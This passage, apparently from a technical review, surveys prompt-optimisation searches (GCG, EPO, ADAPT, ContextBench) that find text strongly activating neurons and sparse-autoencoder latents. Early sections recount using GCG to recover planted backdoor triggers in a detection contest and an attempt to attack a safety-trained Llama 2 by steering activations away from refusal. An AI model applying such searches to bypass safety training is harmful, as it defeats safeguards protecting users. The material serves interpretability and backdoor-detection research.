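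Zhu and colleagues computed every perplexity in the AutoDAN results with Vicuna-13B. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B, a smaller version of the same model, had the lowest values, perhaps partly because the two models are similar. Thompson and colleagues found that using a larger model to compute the cross-entropy produced prompts that people could understand more easily. This slowed the search, and the larger model had to split text into the same tokens as the model under study so that the program could combine their gradients.

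## Evolutionary prompt optimisation: the same search aimed at activations

In January 2024 Thompson and colleagues published evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which turns GCG into a search for prompts that activate a chosen feature. EPO proposes and tests token swaps as GCG does, but its score uses the feature's activation instead of the probability of a reply, and includes a fluency penalty. It also improves several prompts at once, each with a different weight on the penalty. With a single prompt and a weight of zero, EPO is the same as GCG.

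### From attacks to activations

The three researchers had spent part of 2023 on attacks. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes a contest whose organisers had trained Pythia models to answer certain trigger prompts with planted strings. Each of the 100 strings had ten triggers. Contestants knew all the strings but had to find 800 of the 1,000 triggers. The organisers had also trained the models to resist searches such as GCG and PEZ.

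GCG still found prompts that produced every planted string, and the team came first with the smaller model and second with the larger one. But nobody found the organisers' original triggers. Part of the score measured how closely the submitted prompts matched these triggers. Random inputs got about 14% to 16% on this measure, and no team got above 17%.

Straznickas and colleagues then started GCG from the original triggers to see whether it would stay at them. With the smaller model, it moved away from about two-thirds of them, towards prompts that made the planted string even more likely. Many prompts produced each string, and nothing in the score favoured the one used in training. Similarly, a search for the prompt that most strongly activates a feature can end at text quite unlike anything that normally activates it.

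In another part of the contest, the team attacked a safety-trained Llama 2 model and tried using activations as the target. They averaged the model's activations over sample replies of the kind they wanted, subtracted the activations for a refusal, and searched for a prompt that moved the model's activations in the resulting direction. This worked poorly. The score depended partly on text the model generated after the prompt, and changing one token could change the reply, so the score was very noisy. The team still thought the idea was promising and wrote that they would have pursued it with more time.

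EPO does not have this problem because it measures the activation while the model processes the prompt. The model generates nothing, so the score depends only on the prompt.

### The objective

For a prompt t of n tokens, EPO maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i H(m(t_≤i), t_{i+1}), with i running from 0 to n − 1

Here f(t) is the feature's activation, m(t_≤i) is the language model's prediction after the first i tokens, and H is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the actual next token. The objective, f(t) − λC(t), is the penalised score from attack research with an activation as its first term.

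The score f can be any quantity that is differentiable with respect to the prompt's one-hot vectors. This excludes scores that depend on reading a long generated reply, because the program cannot compute a gradient through the model's choice of each new token.

The program takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the penalty. Swapping the token at one position changes the penalty in two ways. The new token may be more or less likely after the tokens before it, and it changes how predictable the later tokens are. A first-order estimate of the first effect is exact, because the model has already computed the probability of every possible token at that position and the effect is linear in the token's one-hot vector. The estimates of the effects on later tokens and on the activation are only approximate.

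AutoDAN keeps the two terms separate when shortlisting candidates. Thompson and colleagues think this probably controls fluency more reliably, but they preferred to avoid tuning another weight.

### One iteration

The program starts with M prompts of equal length, which can be random tokens or text supplied by the user. Each of the M places in this population has its own weight, λ_1 to λ_M. An iteration then has five parts:

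1. Run the model on each prompt to get its activation and cross-entropy, then run it backwards to get the gradient of L_λ.
2. At each position in each prompt, shortlist the k tokens with the best gradient estimates.
3. Make r copies of each prompt, called children. In each child, choose a position at random and replace its token with one drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all M × r children to get their exact activations and cross-entropies.
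5. For each weight λ_j, put the child with the highest L_λj in place j.

All the children compete for every place in the population, whichever prompt they came from. For example, a single swap might give a fluent prompt a much higher activation, and the result could replace a less fluent prompt elsewhere.

One child can also take several places. Thompson and colleagues tried requiring a different child for each place, but that performed substantially worse. They do not explain why, but one likely reason is that the rule forces the program to pass over the best child for some weights. A child that holds several places also gets several sets of children in the next iteration, so the program does more of its searching from the most promising prompt.

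As in GCG, the program chooses only among the new candidates, so it can lose a good prompt.

### How the weights choose between prompts

The results for neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B include eight prompts that balance activation and fluency differently. The table shows L_λ for three of them at three weights.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
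| A: "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" | 2.59 | 81.64 | 4.40 | 2.15 | −1.81 | **−10.62** |
| B: begins "Record Company) and other discoursing folkspackage" | 5.89 | 2,056.80 | 7.63 | 5.13 | **−1.74** | −17.00 |
| C: "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent" | 6.71 | 156,519.75 | 11.96 | **5.51** | −5.25 | −29.17 |

With a weight of 0.1, the program would choose C, which has the highest activation but is gibberish. With a weight of 3, it would choose A, the most fluent. With a weight of 1, it would choose B by a small margin.

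The weight λ sets how much activation must rise to justify a given increase in cross-entropy. Moving from A to B raises activation by 3.30 and cross-entropy by 3.23, so B is better than A whenever λ is below 3.30/3.23, or about 1.02. Moving from B to C raises activation by only 0.82 and cross-entropy by 4.33, so C is better than B only if λ is below 0.189.

Thompson and colleagues used eight weights evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, which are approximately 0.100, 0.193, 0.373, 0.720, 1.39, 2.68, 5.18 and 10. If A, B and C were the only candidates, C would take the place for the smallest weight, B the places for the next three and A the places for the four largest.

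Suppose a swap in A now produced a prompt with an activation of 5.5 and a cross-entropy of 6. The new prompt would replace B in the places with weights 0.373 and 0.720, and A in the place with weight 1.39. The other five places would stay the same.

At the end of a run, the researcher has a set of prompts along the Pareto frontier and can look at them before deciding how much fluency to give up.

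A weighted sum cannot find every prompt on the frontier. For example, a prompt with an activation of 4 and a cross-entropy of 6.5 is more active than A and more fluent than B, so neither A nor B is better on both measures. But A scores better than this prompt at any weight above 1.02, and B does at any weight below that. Trying more weights would not help, because the prompt falls below the straight line between A and B on a graph of activation against cross-entropy.

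The eight prompts are also less varied than their scores suggest. Seven contain the word "discoursing", and some differ by only a word or two. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this to all the children competing together, which quickly fills the population with small variations on one prompt. They compare EPO to a single GCG search that uses extra computation to find more and less fluent versions of its result.

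### Restarts

Both GCG and EPO often got stuck in local optima in these experiments. Thompson and colleagues therefore cut the population to a single prompt every 30 iterations. The program draws a new weight λ_r at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt with the highest L_λr, and rebuilds the population from it.

The range of λ_r favours fluent prompts. If the population consisted of A, B and C, the program would keep A whenever λ_r was above 1.02, which would happen about 93% of the time. Otherwise it would keep B. It would never keep C, because that would require λ_r to be below 0.189.

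Each restart makes the results worse at first because only one prompt remains, but within ten iterations the new population is usually substantially better than the old one at every level of fluency. A restart cannot completely undo a bad start, because it begins from the surviving prompt instead of random tokens. If every prompt in the population is a variation on the same phrase, the survivor will contain that phrase too.

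### Published settings

Thompson and colleagues used the same settings throughout their experiments. The table compares them with those of the original GCG attacks.

| Setting | GCG, 2023 | EPO, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the population (M) | 1 | 8 |
| Tokens to optimise | 20 | 12 |
| Shortlist at each position (k) | 256 | 512 |
| New candidates from each prompt (r) | 512 | 32 |
| Iterations (T) | 500 | 300 |
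| Total candidates | 256,000 | 76,800 |

An EPO run therefore tests 8 × 32 × 300 = 76,800 candidates, less than a third as many as a GCG run, and divides them among eight weights. The shortlists for one 12-token prompt contain 12 × 512 = 6,144 possible swaps, and the program tries 32 of them, about 0.5%, while the original GCG tried about 10% of its shortlisted swaps at each step.

The researchers deliberately used a larger shortlist than in their attack work, where k was 32. They found that small shortlists made the search converge faster but gave significantly less fluent prompts. They suggest that the search should ideally start with a small k to find a promising region quickly, then increase it to keep finding improvements.

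They warn that EPO fails to produce fluent prompts when its settings are poor, but they did not tune those settings systematically. Tuning had made a large difference in the competition, where Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time GCG took to force a chosen output from 120 seconds to 17. EPO may therefore be able to perform better than its published results show.

### Predicting a chosen word

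All the experiments used Pythia-12B, both as the model under study and to measure fluency. The first targets were next-token predictions, scored by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. If the score is positive, the target is the most likely next token. The exponential of the score is the ratio of the target's probability to that of the most likely other token. This task is an easier version of an attack, since the model has to produce only one token instead of a whole string.

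Thompson and colleagues ran EPO twice for each of the tokens "dog", "AI" and "grand". These are some of the results for the last two:

| Target | Prompt | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| grand | "Community Center and Northwinds AFC, speaks during the" | −0.88 | 57 |
| grand | "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its" | 3.48 | 115 |
| grand | "Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its" | 4.87 | 1,481 |
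| AI | "SIIS-A/B as opposed to the what the" | −1.22 | 68 |
| AI | "understand Mori's code. It's data, everything an" | 2.85 | 128 |

The second prompt makes "grand" about 32 times as likely as the next most likely token. Its perplexity of 115 is less than one standard deviation above the average for 12-token passages from the Pile. The third prompt raises that ratio to about 130, but its perplexity is almost 13 times that of the second. For "AI", the highest-scoring prompt scored 4.54 and had a perplexity of 10,989.

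The target is not the most likely token after the most fluent prompts in the table. For both words, prompts with moderately higher perplexity make it the most likely token, and further increases in perplexity bring smaller gains.

### Six neurons

Thompson and colleagues next ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers. They chose neuron 0 in layer 2, neuron 1 in layer 7 and so on, to avoid picking neurons that happened to give good results. The table gives the highest activation in their published prompts at three levels of fluency. A perplexity of 403 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 6, their limit for normal text.

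| Layer | Neuron | Perplexity below 100 | Perplexity below 403 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 6.71 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.22 | 2.54 | 3.41 |
| 12 | 2 | 4.95 | 5.11 | 6.78 |
| 17 | 3 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.62 |
| 22 | 4 | 2.60 | 4.84 | 5.41 |
| 27 | 5 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 4.59 |

Requiring fluent prompts reduced activation much more for some neurons than for others. With perplexity limited to below 100, the layer 17 neuron reached 84% of its highest activation and the layer 7 neuron only 6%. With the looser limit, all six neurons reached between 59% and 89%.

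A small change in the perplexity limit can greatly change the activation found. For the layer 7 neuron, the best prompt with a perplexity below 100 had an activation of 0.22, while a similar prompt with a perplexity of 112 reached 1.98. A researcher who saw only the first prompt might conclude that fluent text hardly activates this neuron. Seeing several prompts from the frontier makes that mistake less likely.

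In layer 27, changing one token activated the neuron. Its activation was −0.11 on the prompt "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." Replacing the final full stop with the letter "m" raised the activation to 2.27, while perplexity increased only from 25 to 29.

### Sixty runs on one neuron

To see how much EPO's result depends on chance, Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases such as "for example". Each run used the same settings but started from different random prompts.

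The highest activation found in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. At least one run therefore found no reasonably fluent prompt that activated the neuron, although another run with the same settings found one that activated it strongly.

A poor run can also mislead researchers about what the neuron does. Many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to about 5, while nearly all the prompts above that level contained a phrase to do with examples. A researcher who had done only the run that peaked at 2.4 would probably have missed the neuron's main pattern, and could not have told from the result that much higher activations were possible.

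The simplest remedy is to repeat the search and keep the best results, but this multiplies the compute needed. Running a single search for longer may help less if it is already stuck. In the one run the researchers tracked over time, the prompts kept improving, but much of the later progress was in the more fluent ones.

### Random directions in the residual stream

Neurons and next-token logits are only a few of the possible targets. To test whether EPO could activate arbitrary directions, Thompson and colleagues drew random vectors in Pythia-12B's residual stream, which has 5,120 dimensions. They used 50 vectors at each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, for a total of 350. The score for a vector v at layer L was

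f(t) = ((x_L(t) − μ_L)/σ_L) · v

where x_L(t) is the residual stream, and the mean μ_L and standard deviation σ_L put it on a standard scale.

They compared three ways of finding a prompt with a high score:

- trying 1,024 prompts made of random tokens
- scanning 100 million tokens of text from the Pile
- running EPO.

Some directions are much easier to activate than others, so the raw scores are not comparable. The researchers therefore used the random prompts as a baseline for each direction. If a is the highest score that a method found, and the random prompts have mean μ_random and standard deviation σ_random, the standardised result is

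z = (a − μ_random)/σ_random

For example, if the random prompts average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a prompt that scores 34 has a z of 6.

Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO found the strongest prompts, and the random prompts scored far lower. EPO raised the score well above the baseline at all seven layers, but by much less in the middle of the model than near either end.

When the researchers counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan did slightly better than EPO, although the results were broadly similar. EPO's clear advantage on these directions therefore came from prompts outside the normal range of text.

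The comparison was not quite even. The researchers did not apply the cross-entropy limit to the corpus passages, because these were real text by definition. Some real text exceeds the limit, so the scan could keep passages that the limit would have excluded if EPO had generated them. But the limit of 6 is about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, so EPO could also use text much less predictable than a typical passage.

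The result does not hold for every target. EPO found prompts that activated the neuron from the 60 runs more strongly than the best corpus passages of similar fluency, but the researchers had 60 searches to draw on. The neuron also responds to recognisable phrases, which a search can combine in ways that people seldom would, while a random direction may not correspond to any particular pattern in text.

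The researchers also measured how much lower the activation was when EPO's prompts looked like ordinary text. For each direction, they picked the most fluent prompt whose score was within a certain distance of the highest. When that distance was three standard deviations, the cross-entropies of the chosen prompts were distributed much like those of passages from the Pile.

The prompts may still be less fluent than those passages. In their attack experiments, Straznickas and colleagues noticed that optimised text of moderate or low perplexity seemed somewhat less fluent than ordinary text of the same perplexity. They suggested that measuring perplexity with several models might reduce the problem.

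### Running time

Each EPO run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on a single RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. At that speed, 60 runs on one neuron take three hours and 20 minutes, and one run for each of the 350 random directions takes about 19 hours.

Whether EPO takes more compute than a corpus scan depends on the number of features. One run evaluates 76,800 candidates of 12 tokens each, or about 920,000 tokens, while the scan covered 100 million. For a single direction, EPO processes less than 1% as much text, not counting the gradient calculations. But one scan can record the best passages for all 350 directions, while 350 searches process about 320 million tokens. With one search per direction, the two methods process the same amount of text at around 108 directions. If each direction needs ten searches because the results vary so much, that number falls to around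 11.

### Escaping local optima

Thompson and colleagues thought better exploration would make the results more consistent. They suggested letting the program insert and delete tokens, as Thompson and Sklar later did in FLRT, and averaging gradients over several neighbouring prompts, as ARCA does.

Graham and colleagues identify EPO's single-token changes as a central weakness, because escaping a local optimum may require changing several tokens at once. Lowering the fluency weight allows the search to pass through some less fluent intermediate prompts, but not those that also reduce the activation.

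## Which search finds the strongest prompts for sparse autoencoder latents

Thompson and colleagues showed that EPO could activate neurons and random directions, but they left comparisons with other searches to later work. Researchers have since made those comparisons, mostly on SAE latents. The two largest seem to contradict each other, since EPO nearly always beats GCG in one and usually loses to it in the other.

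### Why latents became the usual target

Neurons are difficult test cases for a search because it is often unclear what the search should find. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B, it found prompts with higher activations than the best corpus passage, which scored 4.6. But the strongest prompts had little in common. Some contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", while others contained list numbers such as "1:" or the word "depending". The researchers could not work out what the neuron does. They recommended SAE features as the next target because SAEs had begun to separate such mixtures into features that mostly have a single meaning. If a latent responds to only one thing, the search has a definite pattern to find that a researcher can recognise.

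Large sets of latents were also free to download. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* provides 12 SAEs with about 25,000 latents each, and Gemma Scope and Llama Scope offer the same for larger models. For each latent, the public website Neuronpedia lists the corpus passages that activate it most, how often it is active, and an automatically written description. Cardoso and colleagues chose latents because such tools saved them from finding their own targets and running a computationally demanding corpus search. Latents were still used as a test in November 2026, when De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried their trained generator on 512 of them.

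The corpus passages also provide a common scale for latents with very different activations. Cardoso and colleagues divide the activation of an optimised prompt by that of the best corpus passage and call the result the activation ratio. If the prompt reaches 30 and the passage reaches 40, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio above 1 means that the search found a prompt stronger than the best corpus passage, though even stronger prompts may exist. The same prompt would get a lower ratio if scanning a larger corpus revealed a stronger passage.

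### The 2024 experiments

Between May and October 2024, a group of researchers applied EPO to latents in GPT-2 Small and the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 1 2B, and posted the results on a research forum. They began by running Thompson and colleagues' code on a GPT-2 latent that responds to text about legalising or decriminalising something. The first run found a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than any of 24,576 corpus passages. Each passage had 128 tokens, for a total of about 3 million, so this was a much weaker test than Thompson and colleagues' test of random directions, which scanned 100 million tokens.

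For Gemma, the group wrote its own version of EPO, with 8 prompts, 128 candidates per prompt and 750 iterations. Each latent took about five minutes and 768,000 candidates, ten times as many as in the original experiments. The program drew replacement tokens from the model's predictions, and four times out of five it considered only those that were also on the gradient's shortlist. It often changed several tokens at once, averaging 1.5 extra replacements per candidate.

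The researchers scored prompts by the dot product between the residual stream and the latent's direction, leaving out the SAE's bias and scaling. This put every latent on the same scale, which made the fluency weights easier to set. But a token can raise this score without being what the latent responds to. The researchers suspected this side effect when one of the strongest prompts for a latent that responds to repeated tokens included the fragment "shenan", which was not repeated.

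The fluency penalty also led the search to keep choosing odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" as the first token, because Gemma gave them high probabilities at the start of a text. Placing the standard opening of a chat message before each prompt solved this.

The prompts mostly matched what the researchers expected from the corpus passages. This was true for simple latents, such as one for the word "quite", and for more abstract ones, such as one that responds to pairs of antonyms. The researchers did not compare EPO with any other search, so their results show that it works on latents but not whether it works better than other searches.

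### Activating two latents at once

The same group also looked for a prompt that would activate two latents on a single token. One was the legalisation latent and the other responds to Wonder Woman. The simplest score is the sum of the two activations, but the search can then raise one and ignore the other. After trying the sum, the minimum and the maximum, the researchers chose a function called the L0.1 norm:

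L = (a′^0.1 + b′^0.1)^10

a′ = max(0, a + c), b′ = max(0, b + c)

Here a and b are the two activations. The constant c is an offset that lets the gradient reach a latent even when its activation is slightly negative. Taking the maximum with zero prevents one very negative activation from ruling out a prompt.

The small exponent strongly favours balance, as these examples show:

| a′ | b′ | Sum | L0.1 norm |
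|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | about 3,260 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5,120 |

The sum is highest for the first pair, in which one latent is inactive, while the L0.1 norm is highest for the last pair. The L0.1 norm also increases when either activation rises, whereas the minimum does not change when only the larger one rises.

EPO could not activate both latents with a reasonable fluency penalty. When the researchers made the penalty very weak, EPO found a prompt in which both were highly active, although neither reached its maximum. The researchers also spent a few minutes trying to write a prompt by hand. Their attempt ended in "Wonder-weed", but the Wonder Woman latent activated on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed", so no token activated both.

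Cardoso and colleagues later used the same norm with ADAPT and found that some pairs of latents are incompatible. If each latent responds only to its own few tokens, no single token may activate both. They had more success when at least one of the latents responded to a broad context. ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" for a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, Tony Stark being a Marvel character.

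### Rewriting prompts during the search

ContextBench (Graham et al., ICLR 2026) includes the first large comparison of searches on latents. The paper also introduces two variants of EPO, which run as usual but occasionally change many tokens at once to escape local optima.

The first variant, EPO-Assist, gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 iterations and has it write new ones. Some must be grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, while others should test different guesses about what activates the latent. GPT-4o is not given a description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from the prompts EPO has already found. Its suggestions join the population, and EPO continues to edit them.

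The other variant, EPO-Inpainting, uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that learned to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the program does the following:

1. It keeps the quarter of the prompt's tokens on which the latent is most active.
2. It keeps each of the other tokens with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence's structure.
3. It masks the rest and has LLaDA fill them in.

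These tests used 36-token prompts. The program keeps the 9 tokens with the highest activation and about 7 others at random, and LLaDA replaces the remaining 20. This makes the text more natural while keeping the latent's strongest triggers.

Neither variant adds much time to EPO. Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per EPO iteration on one graphics card, so 150 iterations take a little over two and a half minutes. At the speeds they report, ten calls to LLaDA add about 6 seconds, and three calls to GPT-4o add about 20 seconds.

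### The ContextBench results

Graham and colleagues chose 205 latents by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, aiming for variety in three properties: how often a latent is active, how many different words activate it, and whether it responds to single tokens or longer stretches of text. They divided each property into low, medium and high, and found at least two latents for each of the 27 combinations. They excluded latents that are active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

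Each method ran three times per latent, starting from a different piece of web text each time. EPO and its variants optimised eight prompts at once, while GCG optimised one. GPT-4o also wrote prompts on its own, using Neuronpedia's description of the latent and its top corpus passages. The researchers compared each method's highest activation among prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they accept as fluent. The table gives the percentage of latents on which the row's method beat the column's.

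| | GCG | GPT-4o | Corpus passages | EPO | EPO-Assist | EPO-Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 92.4 | 97.3 | 95.1 | – | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| EPO-Assist | 93.7 | 98.7 | 94.9 | 57.0 | – | 42.0 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 92.4 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 60.0 | 56.0 | – |
| GCG | – | 82.1 | 68.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

Some pairs add up to less than 100% because of ties. All three versions of EPO beat GCG, GPT-4o and the corpus on more than 90% of latents. GPT-4o did worst, beating the corpus passages on 17.3% of latents, even though it had those passages to work from. Some of the descriptions it received were misleading.

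The differences between the EPO versions are much smaller. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60% of latents (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%), and EPO-Assist beat it on 57% (47.4% to 66.3%). Rewriting prompts during the search probably helps modestly, but it is unclear from this test which variant is better. Both variants did best on latents that respond to many different words.

These win rates may also cover only Gemma, since the appendix gives almost exactly the same figures for the 102 Gemma latents alone. It is therefore unclear how the methods rank on Llama.

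Average activations are less reliable than win rates here. As multiples of the corpus maximum, the averages were 3.8 for EPO-Inpainting, 3.6 for EPO-Assist, 3.1 for EPO and 2.1 for GCG. But one corpus passage scored 35 on the same scale, when none should score above 1, so for some latents the recorded maximum must differ from what the researchers measured. The win rates are unaffected because they compare methods on the same latent, where every activation is divided by the same number.

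### How ADAPT works

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT after seeing GCG get stuck. In their tests, the starting prompt strongly affected whether GCG found a good result, and prompts optimised in parallel often ended with very different activations. ADAPT therefore uses part of its search to find good starting points and maintains several separate lines of search.

ADAPT begins with a beam search similar to BEAST. It starts from a pool of single tokens, builds longer prompts by adding tokens that the model considers likely, and keeps the prompts that activate the latent most at each length. BEAST only adds tokens at the end, which works badly when the search measures a latent's activation at the last token. If a latent responds only to the word "foo", every extension has to end in "foo" to score well, so the search produces "foo foo foo". ADAPT can also insert tokens in the middle, so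 it can improve the context while keeping the important token at the end.

The program runs several of these beam searches independently, and each one supplies the prompts for a separate group. It then improves the prompts in repeated rounds:

1. Choose at random between two kinds of edit. One swaps in tokens from the gradient's shortlist, as GCG does. The other swaps in tokens that the model predicts at that position.
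2. Make 32 candidates from each prompt and measure their activations.
3. In each group, reserve places for the best prompts found so far.
4. Give the remaining places to the candidates that most improve on their own group's previous best.

The reserved places prevent two problems seen in GCG and EPO. A good prompt cannot be lost just because all its successors are worse, and one group's prompts cannot replace those of every other group. The program also limits each group to twice its fair share of the remaining places. The published tests used three groups with two reserved places each. Beyond these six, the program kept 4 prompts before a round of gradient swaps and 14 before a round of predicted swaps, which take less compute because they need no backward pass.

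### The test on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers spread through the model. They sampled them automatically to cover the same three properties as ContextBench. The score was the highest activation each method reached, whether or not the prompt was fluent. The table again gives the percentage of latents on which the row's method beat the column's.

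| | ADAPT | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 70.4 | 84.0 | 78.6 |
| GCG | 29.6 | – | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| BEAST | 12.8 | 43.6 | – | 50.2 |
| EPO | 21.4 | 36.8 | 49.8 | – |

ADAPT's lead over GCG across 486 latents is very unlikely to be due to chance. ADAPT was also the most consistent across layers. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. The two tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why a method that combines them did well.

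The methods tested different numbers of prompts. If each prompt had 32 candidates per iteration, GCG and EPO tested 6 × 32 × 50 = 9,600, an eighth as many as in Thompson and colleagues' EPO runs. ADAPT tested about 12,000 in its main rounds and thousands more in its beam search, so some of its advantage may come from the extra candidates. But BEAST tested about 41,000 and did no better than EPO, so the number of candidates cannot fully explain ADAPT's advantage.

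Cardoso and colleagues did not include EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting in this test, so there is no direct evidence on whether ADAPT finds stronger prompts than the best variants from ContextBench.

### Why the two studies rank GCG and EPO differently

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in ContextBench, while GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in Cardoso and colleagues' test. Both results can be correct, because the methods had different tasks and resources in the two studies.

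| | ContextBench | ADAPT test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
| GCG | One prompt in each of three runs | Six independent prompts |
| EPO | Eight competing prompts in each of three runs | Six competing prompts |
| Iterations | 150 | 50 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 tokens (8 to 15 for EPO) |
| Activation measured | At the most active token | At the last token |

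The fluency filter hurt GCG's results because GCG does nothing to keep its prompts readable. On the 102 Gemma latents, only 124 of GCG's 306 prompts passed, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. For 22 latents, no GCG prompt passed, and the win rates appear to leave these latents out rather than count them as losses. On the others, GCG was often compared using a weaker prompt because its strongest one had failed the filter.

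Such a filter can also matter a lot on another ContextBench task, in which the search edits a story to change the next word. When Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o in EPO-Assist with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the average effect on the next word became weaker, but the text became more fluent. With the filter, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time.

However, the filter cannot fully explain the gap between EPO and GCG. Without it, EPO's average activation in ContextBench was still 3.33 times the corpus maximum, compared with 2.18 for GCG. The number of prompts also matters, because EPO worked on eight at once in each run and GCG on only one, so EPO had more candidates to choose from at every step.

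In the other study, GCG searched for each of its six prompts separately. If each search had a 25% chance of finding the pattern a latent responds to, at least one of six independent searches would find it 82% of the time. EPO's six prompts are not independent, because variations on one prompt can fill all six places if they score best. Much of EPO's search also went towards fluency, with weights from 0.1 to 15, but fluency did not count towards the score.

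The ranking of GCG and EPO also depends on how activation is measured. When Graham and colleagues used the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the highest at any token, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even with the fluency filter. They consider the average a less useful target, partly because passages that strongly activate a latent often have a low average activation.

The evidence favours ADAPT for reaching the highest activation with a short prompt, followed by GCG with several independent starts. For a strong prompt that must also be reasonably fluent, the evidence favours EPO, probably with occasional rewriting.

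### Words that span two tokens

As Thompson and colleagues point out, an important word that spans two tokens can trap a search that changes one token at a time. Suppose the tokenizer splits "cannabis" into "canna" and "bis", and the prompt currently contains "software", split into "soft" and "ware". The activations and cross-entropies might be as follows:

| Word in the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 0.1 |
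|---|---|---|---|---|
| software | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.60 |
| cannaware | 1.2 | 5.5 | −4.3 | 0.65 |
| softbis | 1.1 | 5.6 | −4.5 | 0.54 |
| cannabis | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.60 |

With a fluency weight of 1, either swap alone lowers the score, although making both would raise it from −3 to 2. With a weight of 0.1, "cannaware" scores slightly better than "software", so the search can reach "cannabis" in two steps. But if "cannaware" had an activation of 0.8, the search could not take this route even without the fluency penalty.

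Testing every pair of token swaps is impractical. A 12-token prompt has 66 pairs of positions, so a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 1.6 × 10^11 paired swaps, which would take more than 13 years to test at the speed of Thompson and colleagues' searches. The 2024 researchers changed several tokens at random, which samples a tiny part of this space. LLaDA and GPT-4o can do better because they propose whole words that fit the sentence.

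### Misleading signals from the score and its gradient

Some latents respond to only one or a few tokens in the vocabulary, so most prompts give the search little signal, and that signal may be misleading. An SAE has far more latents than the activation space has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2, text that moves the activation by 10 along one also moves it by 2 along the other. A search for the second latent scores this as progress and may keep refining text about the wrong subject. Cardoso and colleagues expect this interference to matter most at low activations, where a search usually begins.

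The gradient estimate adds its own errors. To measure them, Cardoso and colleagues took 50 latents of varied difficulty and revisited the intermediate prompts from earlier GCG runs. At each step, they generated 64 new candidates from the gradient's 1,024 top-ranked tokens and 64 from the model's predictions. They then checked the gradient ranks of the tokens that raised the activation.

Improvements were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 shortlisted tokens, whereas an accurate estimate would have placed most of them near the top of the ranking. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to whether a shortlisted token would help. However, the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain and were more likely to produce an occasional large improvement.

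Many of the model's own suggestions also raised the activation despite poor gradient ranks. The lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which GCG would never have shortlisted. Cardoso and colleagues also tried random tokens from the whole vocabulary, and those with better ranks raised the activation more often, so the gradient contains useful information. It seems better at excluding unpromising parts of the vocabulary than at choosing between the tokens that remain. This supports ADAPT's use of both kinds of swap. It also fits with Hofer and colleagues' finding that, on some tasks, GCG attacked AI agents about as well with random shortlists as with gradient-based ones.

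### The effect of the start and of chance

Cardoso and colleagues also tested how much GCG's results depend on where it starts. They picked 50 latents from late layers, with extra weight on difficult ones. They defined difficulty as the inverse of GCG's average activation ratio over all its prompts and iterations, so a latent for which GCG's prompts averaged a quarter of the corpus maximum had a difficulty of 4.

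For each latent, the researchers ran GCG three times from a prompt written by a language model and three times from a prompt of random tokens. The best result from the model-written prompt was higher in 62% of comparisons. This suggests that starting from natural text helps, but the evidence is limited. The researchers used only one prompt of each kind, choosing the two that had given the highest and lowest average activations among the six starting prompts in the main test. Another random prompt might have done better.

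Runs from the same prompt also differed, because GCG randomly chooses which positions and tokens to test. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the highest activation in the corpus. More runs would usually widen the gap, since each one could set a new best or worst. Thompson and colleagues' 60 runs on one neuron varied far more, but each also began from different random tokens.

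With this much variation, a small difference between two methods on a single latent could easily reverse in a second run. Lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out over 486 latents, so the overall win rates are more reliable than the result on any one latent.

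## What an optimised prompt shows about a feature

A prompt with a high activation shows only that one particular text activates a feature. Researchers usually want to conclude something broader, namely that the feature represents whatever the prompt is about. That conclusion rests on three premises:

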